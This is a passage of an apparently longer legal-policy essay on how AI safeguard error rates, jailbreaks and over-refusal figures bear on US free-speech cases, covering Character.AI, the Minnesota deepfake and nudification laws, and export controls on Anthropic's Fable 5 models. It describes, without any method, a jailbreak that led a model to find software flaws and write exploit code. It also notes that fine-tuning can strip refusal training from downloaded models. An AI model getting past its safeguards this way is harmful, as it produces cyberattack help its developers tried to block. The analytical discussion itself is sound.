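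Real attackers also face obstacles that testers do not. Sharma and colleagues told their red teamers which answers were detailed enough, whereas an amateur could not easily tell a correct recipe from a wrong one. A jailbreak can also make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on a set of difficult science questions, and the model's score fell from 74 per cent to 32 with one and 49 with the other. A company that hosts its own model can also monitor users and investigate someone who keeps setting off the classifiers. A laboratory success rate could therefore overestimate or underestimate real harm.

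### How quickly the figures change

Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a measurement can go out of date. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it judged that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". By 1 July, someone had found a jailbreak serious enough to prompt United States export controls, and Anthropic had responded with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". Because the figure covers a known attack that Anthropic had studied, it provides almost no information about how well the classifier would block a new one.

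The overblocking figures changed just as fast. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards at launch triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. The 0.05 per cent in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a share of requests, not sessions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If each session contained 20 requests and 5 per cent of sessions had one block, the rate per request would be 0.25 per cent. Fable 5's classifiers also covered cybersecurity, where legitimate and criminal work look much alike.

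*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August. The latest figures, from November, appear in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 made about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. If Fable 5.1 started from the August level, the two cuts together reduced biology blocks by about 91 per cent in five months.

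Blocks may drop because the classifier has become more accurate, because it misses more of what it should block, or because the company has changed what it forbids. At least some of the change since June came from a change in what Anthropic forbids. Fable 5 originally blocked people from searching source code for security flaws, but Fable 5.1 allows it because Anthropic decided that such searches mostly help defenders. A block that was correct in June would therefore count as an error in September. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before, but the percentages alone are not enough to confirm that.

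A block on Fable also burdens the user less than a block by a library filter did, because the user still gets an answer from an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Claude Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Like asking a librarian to unblock a page, applying takes time and requires an explanation, and it doesn't help a curious individual.

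### Models that anyone can download

All of these figures apply only when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, and anyone who downloads them controls the safeguards.

A user who downloads a model can leave out its classifier, which is a separate program. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but it can be changed. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* reports that further training changed how often six models refused, and someone with the opposite aim can train a model to refuse less. A developer can still measure, at release, how often its model refuses harmful requests, but that figure applies only to people who use the model unaltered, who may well be the majority.

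The developer also loses the ability to repair a fault in copies that people have already downloaded. When Anthropic introduced its new classifier in July, it could apply the change to every Fable 5 user at once. A developer that finds a jailbreak in a downloadable model can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old copies.

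## Questions that come before safeguards in AI cases, 2024 to 2026

Error rates like Anthropic's would be useful evidence under strict scrutiny, but a court can decide an AI case without looking at them. It may find that a model's output is not speech, and so not protected by the First Amendment, or that it is the speech of someone other than the company that is suing. It may also find that the law regulates what a machine does rather than what anyone says, that the challenger has no injury or sued too late, or that the challenger contested the whole law with evidence about only part of it.

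### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google, alleging that a chatbot caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Character Technologies offers Character.AI, a service that lets people converse with invented characters. The company replied that her claims would punish expressive content and violate the rights of millions of users, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

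In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. The defendants had compared chatbots with other media that the First Amendment protects. Conway wanted to know how they were alike in the respects that matter, and Courthouse News quotes her as saying the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", so the company could make the argument again with evidence.

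Judge Conway borrowed her approach from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. FIRE (2025), a free-speech group, argued that Conway was wrong to rely on that opinion and had taken too narrow a view of speech. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts her order with a Georgia state court's suggestion that chatbot output could be expressive.

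Conway saw no evidence of how often Character.AI's safeguards failed, because she was ruling on motions to dismiss, when a judge takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true. But she also held that the app could be a product under product liability law, and at a trial over a defective product the jury can hear whether a safer design was available. Safeguard tests might therefore have mattered more in this lawsuit once the free-speech defence was no longer at issue. According to Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, the parties reportedly settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

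### The scholarly argument

Defenders of First Amendment protection for chatbot output appeal to the rights of the people who make and use chatbots. EFF argues that the output can reflect the expressive choices of creators and users, and that users have a right to receive information. Without protection, it warns, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. According to *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson rely mainly on the rights of listeners. On that view, protection doesn't depend on whether a program can mean anything, because a reader can learn from its output either way.

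Garcia's lawyers answered that output is speech only if it reflects a person's intention to communicate a message, and that listeners have rights only when there is a human speaker. According to the National Constitution Center, they cited a case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners had claimed free-speech rights on his behalf. The judges remarked that even if Blackie had such a right, he could "clearly speak for himself". In a scholarly version of the argument, the law professor Peter Salib argues that a developer does not know what its model will write and the model has no rights, so nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when the model produces text.

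EFF's example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the president is hard to rebut, because such a ban would suppress ideas whether or not a person chose the words. Salib's argument is stronger for output that nobody wants for its ideas, such as working code for a cyberattack. This difference may favour the middle position in a Verfassungsblog (2025) essay, which is that the First Amendment may cover AI output but not necessarily all of it.

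Whether a model's output is speech also determines whether over-refusal matters in court. If users have a right to receive a model's answers, a law that leads a developer to make its model refuse more harmless questions takes speech away from users, and the over-refusal rate measures part of that loss. If the output is not speech, a law could make a model refuse half of all harmless questions without raising a First Amendment problem.

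Developers might instead claim the output as their own expression. The majority in *Moody* treated a platform's choices about which posts to show or remove as expressive. A company that writes rules for what its model may say and trains the model to follow them can make a similar claim about answers that comply. The claim fails for output from a successful jailbreak, because the company was trying to prevent that output.

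### Content or function

A government can concede that people use a tool to speak and still argue that it is regulating only the tool. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes this argument about Grok's image generator and cites rulings to support it. In 2001, a federal appeals court approved an order against code that decrypted films, because the order targeted what the code instructed a computer to do. In 2024, another compared software for defeating copyright locks to lock picks for breaking into bookshops. In 2026, a third ruled that code for making 3D-printed guns was not expressive.

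In the 1990s, US District Court judge Marilyn Patel held that federal rules restricting the export of encryption software were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. She objected that the rules treated encryption differently from other software.

If a judge accepts that a law regulates function, the government faces intermediate scrutiny at most and does not have to show that safeguards would work less well than the law. The argument that a law regulates function fits image and text generators less well than decryption code. Decryption code does the same thing whatever film is on the disc, but a law against generating a certain kind of picture has to define the forbidden function by what the picture shows. The argument is more convincing for a rule that applies whatever the output, such as a duty to keep records.

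### Who may sue, and when

A company can normally assert its users' rights in court only if it has been injured itself, has a close relationship with the users, and shows that something hinders them from suing. Courts relax these rules when a challenger argues that a law covers too much protected speech, but the challenger's interests must still match those of the people it claims to represent. According to the Free Speech Center, Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. Strict safeguards can make it harder to bring such a claim, because the company is then speaking for users whose requests it refuses, as Minnesota argued against xAI.

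Individuals can fail at this stage too. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted an AI-generated video, labelled as a parody, in which Vice President Kamala Harris appeared to say things she had never said. A 2023 Minnesota law made it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent in the 90 days before an election, with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged the law together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the video without the label.

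The federal appeals court for Minnesota ruled against both plaintiffs in *Kohls v. Ellison* in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* quotes the opinion at length. The law covers only videos that a reasonable person would believe, and Kohls had labeled his so that viewers would know not to believe it. That simple safeguard meant he had no prosecution to fear, so he lacked standing on that ground. He also argued that the law would reduce his income by deterring other people from sharing his work, but people had shared the video more than 240,000 times, and he had no evidence that anyone had held back.

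Franson did have standing, because she had passed the video on without the label. But she had waited 16 months to challenge a law she had voted for, and the judges held that the delay justified refusing her an injunction. Her lawyer said the challengers wanted guidance on the constitutional question, but the judges declined to give any. They had no reason to consider how well deepfake detectors work or how often video generators refuse to imitate politicians.

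Kohls had much more success in California with a challenge over the same video. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez suspended most of a state law against deceptive election material in October 2024. The law allowed parody only with a label in type at least as large as any other text in the video, and that label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. Mendez applied strict scrutiny and found that less restrictive remedies were available, including replies from other speakers and existing defamation law. None of these was a technical safeguard, so error rates did not affect his decision.

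A second California law required large platforms to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and remove deceptive election material. This raised the question of detection errors, since a platform that removes deepfakes automatically will sometimes remove genuine videos or parodies. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that had also defeated part of Texas's House Bill 18, so he did not have to decide how accurate the techniques were.

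### What a facial challenger must show

*Moody* concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The lower courts had concentrated on familiar services such as Facebook's main feed. The Supreme Court sent both cases back in July 2024 because a facial challenge requires a judge to take three steps:

1. Work out everything the law covers, including which companies and which of their activities.
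2. Decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment.
3. Compare the invalid applications with the valid ones.

The laws might also have applied to direct messages, email or payment apps, but nobody had examined how. Mendez thought California's election law failed even under this standard because its invalid applications far outweighed its valid ones.

xAI was less successful against another California law, which requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend it. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, which made it hard to find that the company was likely to win. The law concerns what goes into a model and does not restrict what comes out, so Grok's refusal and jailbreak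 rates were irrelevant.

General claims that AI safeguards work would presumably get the same response. Anthropic's published figures are specific enough to avoid it, but in a facial challenge they would cover only one of the companies the law applies to.

### Export controls on two Claude models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, its counterpart with looser safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. On 12 June, after the US government learned of a jailbreak, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both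 models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the order, but Reuters saw a copy. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. News Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's report that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both can be accurate if the order named a risk without supporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about particular countries' military intelligence but applied it to every foreigner, and did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

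Safeguard reliability was part of the reason, but officials said so outside the letter. They told Anthropic that they had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said publicly that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

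The two sides disagreed about how serious the failure was. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company also says that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and that this bypass only let through requests within that margin. On that account, the classifier let through something it was set to block, but the public was in no more danger than before.

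More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and whether unrestricted models had the same ability. The second question was the right one, because withdrawing one model protects very little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

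Safeguards were among the official reasons for lifting the controls. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, after his department evaluated "diversion risks" and he found appropriate safeguards in place. Since Mythos 5 has fewer limits on what it will produce, those safeguards presumably included limits on who could use it.

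The remaining controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained its new classifier to block the reported technique. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, so the episode increased overblocking. Anthropic says that government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the old ones, it is hard to see why the order was necessary. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that his letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no appeal. (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a company challenging the order.)

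That company was Legion LegalTech, a Californian business that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that it asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside. Anthropic did not join the suit, and Legion dropped it once access returned, so the court never ruled on the order.

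A judge would probably have asked first whether using a model over the internet is an "export." The Harvard Law Review essay calls that a considerable stretch, because users see only the model's answers and never its weights or code. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyber weapon. He argues that this theory would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters do not work, and the government would have had to support its view of the filters with evidence. If a judge had treated the order as a restriction on speech, as Patel did with encryption, an improved classifier would have been an obvious less restrictive alternative. Anthropic produced one in less than three weeks, and the government accepted it.

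## X.AI v. Ellison: a ban with no defence for good safeguards, July to December 2026

The Commerce Department lifted its export controls after Anthropic improved a classifier, but Minnesota's ban on nudification technology makes no allowance for better safeguards. A company breaks the law whenever a user makes a forbidden image, however rarely that happens. In *X.AI v. Ellison*, xAI argues that such a law will lead companies to block lawful images too. Minnesota cites xAI's own enforcement figures as proof that Grok's safeguards have failed.

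### What the law forbids

Legislators passed the ban by 197 votes to 1 across both chambers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. According to Davis and Pampuch's *Act Summary* (2026), it bars companies from letting people access, download or use nudification technology. Software "nudifies" a picture or video if it adds an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and the result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person depicted.

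The legislature took its definition of "intimate part" from the state's criminal code. According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), that definition includes the groin, buttocks, breast and inner thigh, so the ban can cover an image that shows no nudity. The state's lawyers accept this, and wrote in their brief that the ban covers an edit that puts a fully dressed person in a Speedo.

The Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606* exempts software that requires "technical skill", defined as substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill by the person controlling the output. Someone can therefore still make the same picture by hand in Photoshop.

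Victims can sue a company for damages, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 (per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch). In its complaint, xAI said a company can be liable even if it neither knew about the image nor intended it (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It also doesn't matter whether the person pictured consented or whether anyone shared the image. The law has no safe harbour for companies that try to prevent misuse.

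### xAI's objections

The law may cover some pictures that few people would call abusive. In a reply brief that Techdirt quotes, xAI listed shirtless men, medical and religious illustrations, political parody and images that users make of themselves. One of its examples shows the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, Gizmodo reports. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator and critic of both Elon Musk and AI tools, gave a simpler example. If she uploaded a photo of herself in a sundress and asked Grok to put her in a bikini, Grok would break the law by complying.

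Minnesota answered that parody is exempt because nobody would take it for fact, and that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. Both answers are incomplete, because an absurd scene can include a realistic body, and a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast surgery cannot photograph the result in advance.

xAI also objected to strict liability, meaning liability without fault. It argued that the law would deter even companies that forbid nudification and enforce their rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users try a million times in a year to make forbidden images and a company stops 99.9 per cent of the attempts. The remaining 1,000 images could cost it up to $500 million, if each counts as a violation.

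Strict liability gives a company a reason to improve its safeguards, since each image it prevents saves it money. But the company faces no penalty for refusing a lawful request, so the safest policy may be to refuse any edit that changes what a person is wearing. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Grok had changed in the state before the judge ruled in September. This supports xAI's prediction that companies will cut features, but it does not show how much lawful use would be lost.

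xAI proposed existing laws as less restrictive alternatives, including Minnesota's deepfake law and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which both deal with sharing. It also cited *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent. That law survived strict scrutiny partly because it required intent and a lack of consent and had exemptions for protected speech, all of which the nudification law lacks.

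Another alternative, closer to the ban than the sharing laws are, would be a law with a safe harbour. It could punish an app built for nudification just as severely while protecting a company whose safeguards had passed a demanding test. Such a law might work less well than the ban, because a company that had passed the test would have less reason to reduce its misses further. Under strict scrutiny Minnesota would have to prove that the law would work less well, but its August brief discussed only the existing laws.

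xAI would also need evidence that its own safeguards could pass such a test. It has pointed to its policy, to the accounts it has suspended and to its lawsuits against users. On appeal it said that Grok Imagine, its image and video tool, has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, MPR News reported. None of this is an error rate. The state's lawyers noted that xAI had supported its request for an injunction with one declaration and a copy of its policy.

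### Minnesota's case for acting at creation

The state first argued that the law regulates a tool, not speech, and that xAI cannot assert the rights of users whose requests the law forbids. In case a judge disagreed, the state also defended the law under intermediate and strict scrutiny. Its main point was that existing laws act too late, because the harm happens when the software makes the image.

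They relied on three women who told legislators that a man they knew had nudified their pictures. He had done the same to dozens of others. Jessica Guistolise said he took a family photo from her private Facebook account, and that when she goes out to dinner she wonders who in the room has seen the results. Molly Kelley was six months pregnant when she found out, and she stopped going to work because she did not know where the material was. In FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*, she said the harm "is at creation".

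This testimony is persuasive evidence that a law against sharing is not enough, because Kelley and Guistolise did not need to know that anyone had shared a particular image to suffer. But their fear depended on the possibility that someone had, so it is weaker support for the state's further claim that all the harm is done once the image exists. An image that its maker deletes before anyone else sees it still violates privacy, but less seriously.

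The safeguards a court should count also depend on when the harm occurs. If the harm occurs when the image is created, only a refusal or a filter that stops the image prevents it, and suspending the user an hour later does not help the person in the picture. If most of the harm comes from sharing, a system that detects an image before the user can post it has largely worked.

The state also gave practical reasons. Removal laws depend on someone finding the image and on the platform having a process for taking it down. Criminal laws require an identifiable offender within the state's reach, yet more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. The Minnesota Legislature's *A bill for an act relating to public safety*, a separate proposal to make it a crime for a person to nudify someone's image, would face the same problem. However, it would apply when the image is created and would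 leave the tool available for lawful uses.

The state justified pursuing the company instead by citing *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a Supreme Court case about file-sharing software that people used to copy music and films. The Court observed that when huge numbers of people misuse a product, a lawsuit against its distributor may be the only practical remedy. That reasoning applies well to an image generator that anyone can use in seconds. But the Court held the *Grokster* companies liable for encouraging infringement, and it treated their failure to develop filters as evidence of that intent. A distributor that had worked hard on filters would have had a better defence in that case, whereas Minnesota's law provides no defence for the same effort.

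The state's lawyers also argued that existing laws must be inadequate because the images kept appearing while those laws were in force. The ban is also inadequate by that standard, because FOX 9 found other sites that still nudified a photograph after the ban took effect. The two approaches should be compared by how many images each prevents, but neither side offered an estimate.

### Does an off switch make the law narrow?

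An xAI witness said in a declaration that the company could selectively deactivate Grok's image-editing feature. Minnesota cited this as proof that the ban is narrow, since xAI could remove the harmful function and keep the rest of Grok. Its lawyers called this "targeted blocking", a phrase from *Playboy*. In *Playboy*, each household could decide whether to block a channel, but Minnesota's block would apply to every user, including someone editing a picture of herself.

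xAI can comply with the law by using the off switch, but whether the law is narrow depends on how much lawful editing that would also block. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Minnesotans edit 10,000 pictures of people a day and 50 of the edits are illegal. If xAI turned off all editing of pictures of people, it would prevent the 50 illegal edits but also block 9,950 lawful ones.

There is also a tension in the state's case, because its lawyers argued both that xAI cannot stop the flood of illegal images and that it can switch off the function that produces them. These claims can both be true if xAI must disable a larger feature to be sure of stopping the illegal images. But needing to disable the larger feature is poor evidence that the law is narrowly tailored. If xAI could turn off only the forbidden images, it would have a nearly perfect safeguard, and the law would restrict little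 of its users' lawful speech.

xAI left an equally large gap. The state pointed out that the company had listed harmless uses of Grok Imagine, such as colouring pages and restored family photographs, without saying how common they are. Most of them don't involve intimate parts, so the ban would not cover them anyway. They would matter only if xAI had to disable them to comply, and it has given no figures on that.

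### What suspensions and reports can prove

In its complaint, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of suspected child abuse material in the United States. It also cited 244 arrests. xAI offered these figures as evidence that it enforces its rules. The Minnesota Attorney General's lawyers used them to argue that the rules don't work, writing that xAI "knows how to identify and quantify illegal uses" but has failed to stop them.

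Neither conclusion follows from the counts alone, because a company may report users whose requests it refused as well as users who obtained an image. The two invented services below make the same number of reports.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to make illegal images | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Attempts stopped before an image appeared | 198,000 | 80,000 |
| Illegal images made | 2,000 | 120,000 |
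| Reports | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Miss rate | 1% | 60% |

To distinguish A from B, a court would need to know how many people tried to get an image and how many succeeded. xAI could count only the attempts it detected. An outside tester could supply some of the missing data by sending Grok a fixed set of forbidden requests and recording the results.

The reports also measure something different from what the law forbids. NCMEC's reports concern children, while most of the women who testified for the ban described images of adults. Some reports may concern pictures of children who do not exist, which a law about identifiable people does not cover, or abusive files that a user uploaded and Grok did not make.

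If courts treat every report as a failure, a company that looks less carefully for child abuse material will also appear to have a safer product. Federal law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material that they find, but it does not require them to look for it.

The figures do show that many people tried to misuse Grok, so the state was responding to a real problem. They also give some support to the argument that criminal law reaches few offenders, since there was about one arrest for every 287 reports. However, several reports may concern the same person, some offenders live abroad, and an arrest can take months.

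Minnesota had other evidence that xAI expected misuse. SpaceX, which owns xAI, warned investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over" how other people use its AI. According to the state, SpaceX also set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible litigation losses, including claims over Grok's images. Companies write such warnings to protect themselves, and the warnings don't show how often a safeguard fails, but they make it harder to argue that the failures were unforeseeable.

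### Three million images in 11 days

The estimate of 3 million sexualised images counts Grok's output and doesn't measure how many images xAI caught. In March 2026 RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, gave legislators the results of a study of an image tool's first 11 days on a social media site. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office identifies the tool as Grok and the site as X. The researchers estimated that about 65 per cent of the images were photorealistic and sexualised, a rate of 190 a minute, and that 23,000 depicted children.

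These figures imply that Grok made about 4.6 million images in all. The researchers apparently estimated the share that were sexualised and applied it to the total, but the passage in the state's brief does not name them or explain how they chose and classified the images. The estimate could be quite accurate if they sampled at random, but badly wrong if they started with accounts known for sexual content.

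Even an accurate estimate would not be a miss rate, because it leaves out the requests that Grok refused. "Sexualised" is also a different category from "nudified", and could include invented people, people already in swimwear and users who edited their own pictures. Still, the number is so large that the state does not need most of the images to meet the law's definition. If only one in a hundred did, Grok would have made 30,000 such images in 11 days, or more than 2,700 a day.

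The estimate is too old to show how well Grok's safeguards worked by the time of the lawsuit. In August 2026 FOX 9, a Minnesota television station, asked Grok to nudify a photograph it had used in a test in April. Grok refused, with a message that the picture had not passed moderation. One refusal is weak evidence, because even a safeguard that missed half of all forbidden requests would have a 50 per cent chance of refusing any one of them. A tester would need about 300 refusals in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was below 1 per cent. The refusal also may not show how Grok behaved elsewhere, because xAI had said it would suspend features in Minnesota.

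### The rulings

xAI sued on 27 July and two days later asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a judge can hold a hearing. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested to Frank that the harm was not immediate. He had asked the two sides to agree on a way of preserving the status quo until a hearing, but they could not.

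The US Justice Department entered the case on 18 August with a statement that broadly supported xAI. According to Constantin, the department argued that the Minnesota law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It took no position on the injunction.

At the hearing stage, Minnesota argued that any harm to xAI was financial and small because the company could adjust its tool. An easily adjusted safeguard can therefore weaken a company's request for an injunction by making the cost of obeying the law look modest. The state also pointed to its ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect the same day. Opponents of that law had sued within weeks, early enough for a judge to rule before August.

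On 4 September Frank denied the preliminary injunction too, again because of the delay and the lack of irreparable harm. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he left open the possibility of a permanent injunction.

Techdirt criticised him for letting a three-month delay outweigh a possible loss of free speech. The criticism is partly fair, because xAI's users would lose access to lawful images regardless of when the company sued. But the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, requires separate proof of irreparable harm even in free-speech cases. It had reversed another injunction in 2026 because the trial judge had presumed such harm.

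Frank never evaluated Grok's safeguards, but the images they had failed to prevent influenced his decision. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest favoured the state "steeply", citing "the resulting proliferation of photorealistic sexualized images". He was describing nudification technology in general and did not need an error rate for Grok. Evidence that safeguards fail can therefore count against a company before a judge reaches the constitutional question, and at that stage nobody has to compare the failures with those of another law.

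*xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (Miller, 2026) reported on 9 September that Frank had also refused to suspend the law while xAI appealed. But on 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction for the duration of the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have thought that xAI had not waited too long, that the law is probably unconstitutional, or both. xAI had raised its "rigorous protections" in the appeal, but nothing in the order indicates that they affected the decision.

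No later ruling had appeared by early December 2026. Frank had already put Minnesota's motion to dismiss the lawsuit on hold, so neither court had said which level of scrutiny applies or whether a company's safeguards are relevant to it.

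## What AI error rates would prove under each legal test

No judge in an AI case has yet had to compare a safeguard's error rates with the law it might replace. To see how the comparison would go, suppose a state bars anyone under 18 from using companion chatbots, which hold ongoing, human-like conversations with their users, and requires companies to check every user's age.

Congress is considering a similar ban. Senator Josh Hawley's office reports in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April. His substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), would require companies to block users from their AI companions if an age check identifies them as minors.

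### One ban and one safeguard

All the numbers in this example are invented. Teenagers in the state have a million conversations a year with companion chatbots. In 1,000 of these, a chatbot with no safeguard would encourage self-harm. Those 1,000 conversations involve 100 vulnerable teenagers, who have ten each. The ban keeps out 80 per cent of teenagers, and the rest borrow an adult's account.

The alternative is a safeguard that every company runs for all its users. It misses 5 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly cuts off 1 per cent of harmless conversations. An improved version makes a tenth as many errors of each kind.

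| | Harmful replies | Teenagers who get at least one | Teenagers' harmless conversations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Ban alone | 200 | 20 | 799,000 |
| Safeguard alone | 50 | 40 | 10,000 |
| Ban and safeguard | 10 | 8 | 801,000 |
| Improved safeguard alone | 5 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Ban and improved safeguard | 1 | 1 | 799,000 |

If misses are independent, as assumed in the middle column, a teenager who has ten dangerous conversations has a 40 per cent chance of receiving at least one harmful reply with the first safeguard and a 5 per cent chance with the improved one.

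### Strict scrutiny

If a judge accepted that a chatbot's output is speech, the ban would probably face strict scrutiny, because it singles out a kind of conversation and denies teenagers much that they have a right to hear. Two think tanks make this argument against the GUARD Act. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) and the R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* both object that the bill is not content-neutral. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* compared lawsuits over chatbots with *Brown*, the video game case.

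The state would have to prove that the safeguard alone would protect teenagers less well than the ban alone. Whether it could depends on whether the judge counts harmful replies or teenagers. The safeguard lets through 50 harmful replies and the ban lets through 200, so the ban fails the test if the judge counts replies. The tenfold improvement in the safeguard doesn't change that result, because the original already let through fewer replies than the ban. But those 50 replies reach 40 teenagers, while only 20 get past the ban. If the judge counts teenagers, the ban passes when compared with the original safeguard and fails when compared with the improved one.

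For encouragement to suicide, counting teenagers makes more sense than counting replies, since a single reply may be enough to cause the harm. This count is imperfect because it ignores how many harmful replies each teenager receives. The 20 who get past the ban each receive all ten, while the 40 whom the safeguard fails receive 1.25 on average. For a milder harm that builds up with repetition, counting replies is better.

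Improving a safeguard changes the result only if the safeguard then fails less often than the ban would. The state therefore needs evidence of how many teenagers would evade its age checks, which nobody had for COPA.

The over-refusal rate matters much less here. The safeguard would have to cut off 80 per cent of harmless conversations before it restricted teenagers' speech as much as the ban does. Adults also don't have to prove their age under the safeguard, although they lose 1 per cent of their harmless conversations. If the company ran the safeguard only for minors, it would need age checks too, and the safeguard would lose part of that advantage.

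The state's best answer is that harmful replies are only part of the problem. Hawley's text includes a finding that AI companions manipulate emotions and exploit children's "developmental vulnerabilities". If the harm is a teenager's dependence on a chatbot, a safeguard that stops only talk of self-harm does not address it, so the safeguard's measured error rates are irrelevant. The state would then have to prove that such dependence causes serious harm. The challenger would need a different alternative, such as a limit on how long a minor can spend with a chatbot.

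### Intermediate scrutiny

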